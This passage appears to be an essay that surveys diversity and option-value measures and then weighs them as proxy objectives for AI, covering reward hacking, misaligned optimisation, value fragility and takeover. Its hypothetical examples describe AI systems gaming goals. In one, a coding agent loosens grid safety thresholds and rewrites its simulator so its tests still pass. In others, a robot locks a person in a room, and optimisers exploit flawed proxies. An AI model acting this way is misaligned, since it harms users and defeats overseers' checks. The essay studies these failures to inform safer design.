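Martin Weitzman's measure of diversity adds up a collection one item at a time. The first item has a set value, and each later item adds its distance from the nearest item already included. The diversity of the collection is the largest total that any order gives. Suppose a single species is worth 10, a lion and a tiger are 2 apart, and a tortoise is 10 from each of them. All three score 22. The lion and the tiger score 12 and the lion and the tortoise score 20, although a count would give both pairs the same score.

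Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe add up the values of features instead of adding up distances. Each feature counts once if at least one member of the collection has it. If being a big cat is worth 8, a mane 2, stripes 2 and being a tortoise 10, the three collections again score 12, 20 and 22.

The sum of features is another version of Kreps's formula. Each feature stands for something people might turn out to need, and any species with that feature meets the need equally well. In *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, Nehring developed a similar account of freedom of choice and gave a simple proof of Kreps's theorem.

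Someone still has to choose the features and their weights, and nobody has a complete list of features for animals and plants. Many conservationists therefore use evolutionary history as a stand-in. They measure the phylogenetic diversity of a group of species, which is the total length of the branches that connect them on the evolutionary tree. They hope that species with long separate histories will have different features, including ones that nobody has yet thought to measure.

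### A test of the stand-in

In *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably* (2018), Mazel, Pennell and colleagues tested this hope on more than 15,000 species of mammals, birds and tropical fish. They plotted each species as a point in a space whose dimensions were traits such as diet, body mass, and where and when the animal feeds. They then measured a group's functional diversity, the variety of its forms and ways of life, as the volume its points enclosed.

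The researchers divided the species into pools, such as all the birds in one region or all the members of one family. From each pool they selected groups of various sizes in three ways: at random, to maximise phylogenetic diversity, and to maximise functional diversity directly. They scored the phylogenetic method by how much of the possible improvement in functional diversity over random choice it achieved. For example, if random groups have a functional diversity of 40, the best possible groups have 90 and the phylogenetic groups have 49, the method has gained 9 of a possible 50 and scores 18 per cent.

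The actual average score was also 18 per cent. The paper's abstract calls this an 18 per cent gain over random choice, which is a slightly different quantity. Scores for individual pools ranged from −85 to 92 per cent, and 88 per cent of the pools had a positive score. But these scores are based on averages across a thousand selections by each method. When Mazel and colleagues compared single selections, the evolutionary method did worse than random choice 36 per cent of the time.

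One reason is that close relatives can live very differently. In the Sahara, cheetahs share their range with a small desert cat. A method that maximises evolutionary history tends to select only one of the two, and the selected set loses a lot of functional diversity if it leaves out the cheetah. In New Guinea, by contrast, many bat species diverged long ago but still have similar traits, so the method selects them all even though they add little functional diversity.

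Owen, Gumbs and colleagues (2019) objected in *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity* that a few ecological traits are far too narrow a test. Conservationists value evolutionary history for all the features it may preserve, including ones that might be useful in future. The venom of a funnel-web spider led to a possible treatment for brain damage after a stroke, and a substance in the milk of Tasmanian devils fights resistant bacteria. A study limited to diet and body mass would not have counted either benefit.

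Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2019) agreed in their reply that theirs was only one test and that other traits might give other results. But they called the examples of the spider and the Tasmanian devil anecdotal, and asked for data on whether saving evolutionary history brings people such benefits.

Owen and colleagues are right that the test covers only part of what the stand-in is for. But their defence makes the stand-in very hard to test, because nobody can measure unknown features. Anyone who wants to preserve humanity's unknown future options faces the same problem. A stand-in that works well on average is also less useful to them, because humanity has only one future, while conservationists can spread their risk over many projects.

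### Keeping humanity's future open

Some philosophers have proposed keeping options open as a goal for humanity. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord recommends a long reflection, a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything that would settle the matter. William MacAskill worries about value lock-in, in which a powerful technology such as advanced AI fixes one set of values for a very long time.

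Kreps's formula supports the long reflection, since people who don't yet know what is best have a reason to keep several futures available. But waiting is risky. Suppose there are two visions of a good future, each equally likely to be the right one. The right one is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing, so choosing now is worth 50 on average. Suppose also that a century of reflection would reveal the answer, but that each year brings some risk of a disaster that destroys both options. Waiting is worth about 90 if that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, but only about 37 if it is 1 per cent, in which case choosing at once is better.

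Ord proposes that humanity greatly reduce its risk of extinction before the long reflection begins, which makes waiting much more attractive. Even then, the benefit depends on how unsure people are. If they are already 90 per cent confident in one vision, waiting a century at the lower risk gains them almost nothing. The calculation also leaves out everyone who lives and dies during that century without the benefits of the better future.

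Open options are also worth less if people have to choose before they finish reflecting. Foster gives the example of a film-goer who is sometimes in the mood for dancing and sometimes for fighting.

| Film | In the mood for dancing | In the mood for fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 |
| A mixture | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fighting | −3 | 3 |

If she knows her mood before she buys a ticket, she will never choose the mixture, so losing that option does her no harm. If she has to buy the ticket first, and the moods are equally likely, all three films are worth zero on average, but only the mixture is sure not to disappoint her. Similarly, people could let compromise futures go if they trust the long reflection to succeed, but should keep them if they doubt it.

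### Bad options and options that exclude one another

Kreps's formula assumes that the person will choose the best option on the menu. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) compares a menu with a good option x and a worse option y to a menu with x alone. Someone choosing for themselves, whose tastes might change, would rather have both options. If chance makes the selection, x alone is better, because adding y can only make the outcome worse. Foster imagines a mortal enemy choosing from the menu, which makes every extra option a potential danger.

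Humanity's options are open to many people, not all of them careful. If a laboratory keeps samples of a lethal virus, anyone who can get in has the option of releasing it. If the chance of a release is one in a thousand each year, it is nearly 10 per cent over a century. Yet destroying the samples would still count as a loss in a simple tally of options. A better measure would be based on a forecast of which options people will have later, given how they really behave. It would therefore include the risk of a pandemic, which would close far more options than it opened. Heitzig and Potham's metric partly does this by allowing for people's mistakes.

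No one can keep every good option open. Leaving a forested valley alone usually preserves the choice between a forest and a reservoir, because people can build the dam later. But if a town downstream will run out of water this summer, waiting keeps the forest but sacrifices the town. Other options disappear if no one acts. For example, the chance to record a language is lost when its last speakers die. One group's options may also depend on another's restraint. People can keep the option of leaving Mars untouched only by stopping everyone who wants to settle it now.

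An AI that tried to maximise people's choices would have to make many such trade-offs. Somebody would also have to decide which preferences to include and how much each one counts, because Kreps's formula, POWER and the sum of features all average over possible preferences. This weakens the attraction of the idea, which is that the AI doesn't need to decide what is good for people. A very wide range of preferences includes many that no human has ever had, while a narrow one risks imposing the preferences of today's designers on people who are not yet born. Simply counting options doesn't avoid the decision either, since an AI that counted the things a person could pick up might tear a book into 300 pages to raise the total.

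A far more modest rule is to prefer the more reversible of two actions when their expected results are about equal. This partly escapes the problem. Turner and colleagues prove that if a machine can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. This holds whichever reward functions are averaged, so people don't have to agree on a list of preferences before trusting the result.

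But the bound concerns only what the machine itself can undo, so, like reachability, it allows the robot to lock someone in a room and keep the key. The rule protects people only if they can reverse the action themselves or count on the machine to do so. It also gives no guidance when every available action is irreversible, as with the valley and the town.

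## Why these measures separate from value under optimisation, and proposed repairs

Many of the failures described so far have the same form as the locked room. A change turns a world x into a world T(x) that is much worse for people, but leaves a measure M the same, or nearly the same. If M(T(x)) = M(x), any rule that depends only on M treats the two worlds alike, whether the rule is to maximise M, penalise changes in it or keep it from falling. The machine then chooses between them on other grounds, such as which takes fewer resources.

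A proxy can be useful even if it leaves out some things that matter. A smoke alarm doesn't detect floods, for example, but it is still useful because we rely on it only to warn of fire. The omissions become a problem when a machine can make a harmful change that the proxy doesn't measure and has even a slight incentive to do so.

### Swapping pleasant outcomes for painful ones

For empowerment, a short proof shows that such changes exist. The mutual information between an action A and the state S′ that follows is

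I(A;S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a)/p(s′)],

where p(s′|a) is the chance that action a leads to state s′, and p(s′) is the overall chance of s′. Now exchange the states by any one-to-one rule, so that whatever used to lead to s′ leads to its replacement instead. Every term in the sum reappears with the same probabilities, attached to a different state, so the total stays the same. This is true for every way of choosing actions, so the maximum, which is the empowerment, stays the same too.

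Suppose four buttons open doors to a concert, a garden, a kitchen and a library. Someone then replaces these places with four rooms that each cause a different kind of pain. The person pressing the buttons has 2 bits of empowerment in both cases. For empowerment to stay the same over a longer period, the pain must also leave the person able to do everything they could before, as constant toothache might.

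The proof only partly applies to effective empowerment, because people behave differently when outcomes hurt. If one room is pleasant and three are painful, the person always presses the same button and scores 0 bits. But if all four hurt equally, the person has no reason to prefer any button and may score 2 bits again. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power gives every possible goal the same weight, so exchanging the goals reorders the terms in its sum without changing the total.

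Measures based on description length have a similar weakness. Suppose a record of a society has one bit for each day of each person's life, with 1 for a good day and 0 for a miserable one. A short, fast program can flip all these bits. Flipping them changes the record's Kolmogorov complexity by at most about the length of that program, and by the slow growth law its logical depth stays nearly the same. A learner that can find the patterns in one record can find the same patterns in the other, so compression progress doesn't distinguish them either. In a physical description of the world, no single bit marks a good day, and a program that made the equivalent changes in people's brains might be long, but it would still be far shorter than a description of the whole society.

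The table gives one such change for each measure.

| Measure | Change that barely affects the score | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | Replacing a library with noise that takes as many bits to describe | The contents of the books |
| Logical depth | Felling a forest and keeping one acorn | The forest |
| Effective complexity, without added constraints | Exchanging one set of accidental details for another | Particular memories and events |
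| Compression progress | Replacing discoveries with revealed encryption keys that save as many bits | Knowledge of the world |
| Empowerment | Exchanging pleasant outcomes for painful ones | Freedom from pain |
| Number of options | Replacing every option with a worse one | Anything worth choosing |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | Locking a person in a room and keeping the key | The person's liberty |
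| AUP | Building a second robot to do the work | Whatever the second robot destroys |
| Depth saved by the human record, D(u) − D(u/h) | Replacing a living society with a complete archive | Everyone alive |

Combining measures helps when a change that barely affects one measure affects another. A weighted sum of empowerment and logical depth would reflect the loss of a forest if that loss reduced what people could do. But replacing pleasure with pain can leave both measures almost unchanged, so no weighting of the two would prevent it.

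### Complex values and complex outcomes

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, argued in 2010 that complex values can lead to a simple universe, so Yudkowsky's thesis that human values need a long description doesn't support complexity as a proxy for value. Dai imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human and one much stronger wish, to fill the universe with matter in a state of pure pleasure. The alien's values are at least as complex as ours, but a powerful machine that acted on them would produce a very simple universe.

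Something similar might be true of people. Dai suggested that most human values may be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, so the few that always benefit from more would determine how nearly all the remaining resources are used. Suppose that friendship, art and adventure for everyone take up 1 per cent of the available matter, and that people decide after long reflection to use the rest to produce as much happiness as possible. If one arrangement of matter produces the most happiness per kilogram, 99 per cent of their universe will consist of copies of it. Many people would find that future horrible because it is so repetitive, but their objection comes from the particular things they value rather than from how many things they value.

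The length of the list does set an upper limit on complexity. A program could contain full descriptions of someone's values and of what is physically possible, then search through every outcome and print the best one. The best outcome's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most about the combined length of the two descriptions, and may be far lower.

Very simple worlds often seem to be bad ones. In their work on defining catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues discuss a Minecraft world with a billion cells and 440 kinds of block. Apart from some standard code, a Python program needs only 12 symbols to make every arrangement equally likely, and another short program fills the world with air. They argue informally that no program of 12 symbols or fewer could pick out a city that a player would want. But a program that short couldn't pick out a city the player would detest either, such as one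 where every building looks like a giant spider. A rule requiring a minimum complexity would exclude the empty world but allow the city of spider-shaped buildings. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether there is any fundamental reason why simple states are unlikely to be desirable.

### Optimising a goal that leaves things out

Because of invariance, a measure may fail to favour the better of two worlds, but this does not mean that a machine will choose the worse one. Competition for resources can explain why it would. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a robot whose goal includes only some of the attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources force the robot to trade one against another.

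Their example is a system that recommends content online. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. If it lowers the other two equally, the total rises to 20, when all four scores are 5, and then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are about 7 each and the other two are 0.

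Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when the loss has no limit. They assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. A robot with an incomplete goal will then eventually push utility below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Suppose well-being starts at 10, and earning revenue of r reduces it by r²/10. Total utility is then 10 + r − r²/10. It peaks at 12.5 when r is 5, returns to 10 when r is 10, and reaches −890 when r is 100. A robot that maximises revenue has no reason to stop at any of these points. But if well-being couldn't fall below zero, the robot would have to stop at r = 10, where total utility is the same as at the start.

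Empowerment fits this model if comfort and control compete for the same resources, because a machine that maximises control then has a reason to take resources from comfort. Logical depth fits less well because it is a property of the whole world that overlaps with many of the attributes people value separately, rather than being one of them. The theorem therefore applies to it only by analogy.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy can never reduce the true reward. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) in the opposite order to the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot never chooses at random. A proxy that rewards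 cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

Once the robot can also choose at random, almost every proxy is hackable. The only exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does and the case where one of the two rewards is constant, so that it expresses no preference at all. Even a proxy that ranks the individual outcomes correctly can fail:

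| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the kitchen | 3 | 3 |
| Clean the bedroom | 2 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between the kitchen and nothing | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The coin toss scores higher than the bedroom under the proxy but lower under the true reward. A formula for depth or empowerment, which nobody fitted to human preferences, is very unlikely to pass this test. But the test is strict, because a proxy fails if it reverses the order of a single pair of policies, even if no training process would ever lead from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research on when a hackable proxy is safe in practice.

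### How much a safe goal must specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much information about human preferences a safe proxy needs. They study goals that reward outcomes rather than actions. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid, and its goal is to minimise outages and pass simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks, but they couldn't list all the others in advance.

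Random behaviour is much safer in this theory than skilled pursuit of the wrong goal. An untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent one with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world. For a very capable machine to do better than a safety threshold V†, its proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × d

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the average chance that the machine could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest to reach. The factor d, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal falls further below V†. If V† is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001, d is about 4 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues expect the true figure to be far higher, since it might take terabytes to specify one safe outcome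 and the machine would need millions or billions of alternatives in case the first was out of reach.

A definition of logical depth or empowerment carries at most a few thousand bits of information. But the theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a garden is good reveals nothing about the value of the same garden with one more tulip. A second version lets the machine generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Like Yudkowsky's counting argument, the theorem therefore rules out by assumption the simple pattern that anyone who proposes a complexity measure hopes to capture.

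### How fragile is value?

In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a broader version of Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. In this version, if two agents' values differ slightly even after reflection, a future optimised intensely for one agent's values will be worth little by the other's. The usual argument is a version of Goodhart's law, in which two similar sets of values match on familiar situations but diverge on everything else that a powerful optimiser can reach. On this argument, the best world by one set of values is no better by the other than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth almost nothing.

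The claim has clear exceptions. A future with as many paperclips as possible fully satisfies someone who wants at least one paperclip. A person who cares mainly about preventing suffering could accept a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks. Carlsmith also thinks that if an agent's wishes are easy to satisfy, a little concern for someone else's values may be enough to make the future good for both.

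In an earlier essay, Carlsmith notes that the argument sets no limit on how small the difference in values can be, so it should apply between people too. Some of his friends would be happy with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky would count as the loss of nearly all value. Yet Carlsmith would not be surprised if the futures that other people chose after reflection turned out pretty great by his own standards. If he is right, something limits the damage from small differences between people. That limit may not hold for machines, which differ from people far more than people differ from one another.

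These doubts about fragility offer some reassurance about a machine that has learned most of what people value and missed a little, but much less about one that pursues logical depth or empowerment, which aren't slightly mistaken versions of human values. A measure that scores pleasure and pain the same omits something nearly everyone considers important.

Language models offer an alternative to formulas if, as Barnett argued, they already grasp human concepts well. In an essay about the claim that AI systems have alien motives, Carlsmith argues that models learn what helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty mean very early, from human writing. By contrast, evolution could not have aimed our ancestors directly at genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. Knowing what honesty means doesn't make a model honest, but Carlsmith thinks a concept learned early is more likely to shape the model's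 motives. In a comment he quotes, Yudkowsky says that current technology is too poor for a near miss on human values to be the main worry. Yudkowsky instead describes a machine that gets parts of its goal roughly right in training, but whose ideal world outside training is nothing like what its developers hoped for.

Carlsmith accepts that a long-term goal with even small errors would lead to a nearly worthless world if a machine optimised it hard enough. He therefore wants developers to build machines that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, rather than machines that steer the whole future. In his example, a slightly wrong concept of a cat is usually good enough for recognising photographs of cats, but a search for the most cat-like image possible may exploit its errors. Complexity measures are also safer when they are used only to recognise things, such as the last copy of a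 book.

### Using the measure as a weak penalty

AUP and similar methods already use measures this way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the ideal case, in which the robot leaves every attribute its goal omits unchanged. If the goal values the remaining attributes correctly, any progress the robot makes on it also benefits people.

In the recommendation system example, however, this rule prevents any improvement. Diversity and well-being stay at 7 each, which uses 98 of the 100 units of resources. Revenue and engagement already have the highest total that the remaining 2 units allow, so the system does nothing. People would have preferred to give up some diversity and well-being for a total of 20 across all four.

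Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that a person keep changing the robot's goal. The person first lets the robot trade diversity against revenue while well-being and engagement stay fixed. This brings diversity and revenue to 5 each, raising their combined score from 8 to 10. The person then does the same with well-being and engagement, and the total for all four reaches 20. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, repeating such steps leads to the best possible state. But the person must know which attributes matter most at each step, and the robot must not change the world faster than people can react or stop them from correcting it.

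A penalty based on a general measure is meant to protect attributes that nobody has listed, and it gives the machine no reason to push the measure to extremes. But if the easiest way to do the task hurts people without affecting the measure, the penalty won't prevent the harm.

### Limiting how hard the machine optimises

Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits of information a designer can provide, there is a proxy that does better on average than acting without information, provided it is optimised only a little. This holds as long as some of the best uninformed policies are sometimes better than others. They call the result Goldilocks' law. It doesn't show that logical depth is such a proxy, or how much a designer should optimise one.

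Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require a proxy to be correlated with the true reward under a base policy, such as the way people already behave. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times among ordinary drivers. When a learning system optimised speed without restraint, this correlation broke down and journeys took longer than under the base policy.

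They therefore penalise the system for moving away from the base policy, and prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. To see where such a bound comes from, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let ρ be their correlation. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward. The error can add at most √(1 − ρ²) × δ to the proxy's gain, where δ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how differently the new policy divides its time among situations and actions. It follows that

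true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × δ) / ρ.

Suppose ρ = 0.6. If a small departure, with δ = 0.5, raises the proxy by 0.5, the true reward rises by at least 0.17. If the system departs further, to δ = 2, and the proxy has risen by 1.2, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.67. Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control and a language model trained on human feedback. It prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty, which compares the policies' actions but not the situations they lead to.

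Szabo's observation that deep objects tend to be valuable is a correlation of this kind, drawn from things that evolved or that people made. A machine that stayed close to ordinary human behaviour might be able to use it. But estimating the correlation would require people to judge how good many outcomes are. The machine would also have to avoid anything people never do, because doing it would make the divergence infinite and the bound useless. That would rule out many of the discoveries people want from advanced AI. Heitzig and Potham's soft maximisation, which sometimes chooses a plan it rates as worse, gives up performance for a similar reason.

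### Combining the measure with learned preferences

A designer could add a complexity measure to a model of what people want:

reward = learned score + c × measure.

Unlike empowerment, the learned score can distinguish the concert from the painful rooms. But as with the curiosity reward, the designer would have to cap the measure to stop it from outweighing everything else. A safer arrangement would use the measure only as an alarm. The machine would follow the learned score, but ask a person before doing anything that would sharply reduce somebody's empowerment or destroy something deep relative to what would remain.

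Suppose the learned model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 100, and the alarm misses one in five. If their errors are independent, only one harmful plan in 500 gets past both. This estimate is too low for a strong optimiser, which searches through many plans and may settle on one that scores well because both checks fail. A plan that causes pain without reducing anyone's options gets past the alarm every time, so only the learned model can stop it.

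Feedback can also correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy for its repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as a reference policy. The repaired proxy is therefore not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, though the guarantee is weak if the reference policy earns little true reward. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the machine keep learning after it starts work, from people's comments on what it did and from their answers when it asks about outcomes it is unsure of.

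These methods give up much of a formula's appeal, as OMNI did when it used a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. People have to judge what is good, and keep doing so as the machine reaches situations nobody has judged. Someone also has to decide whose judgements to collect.
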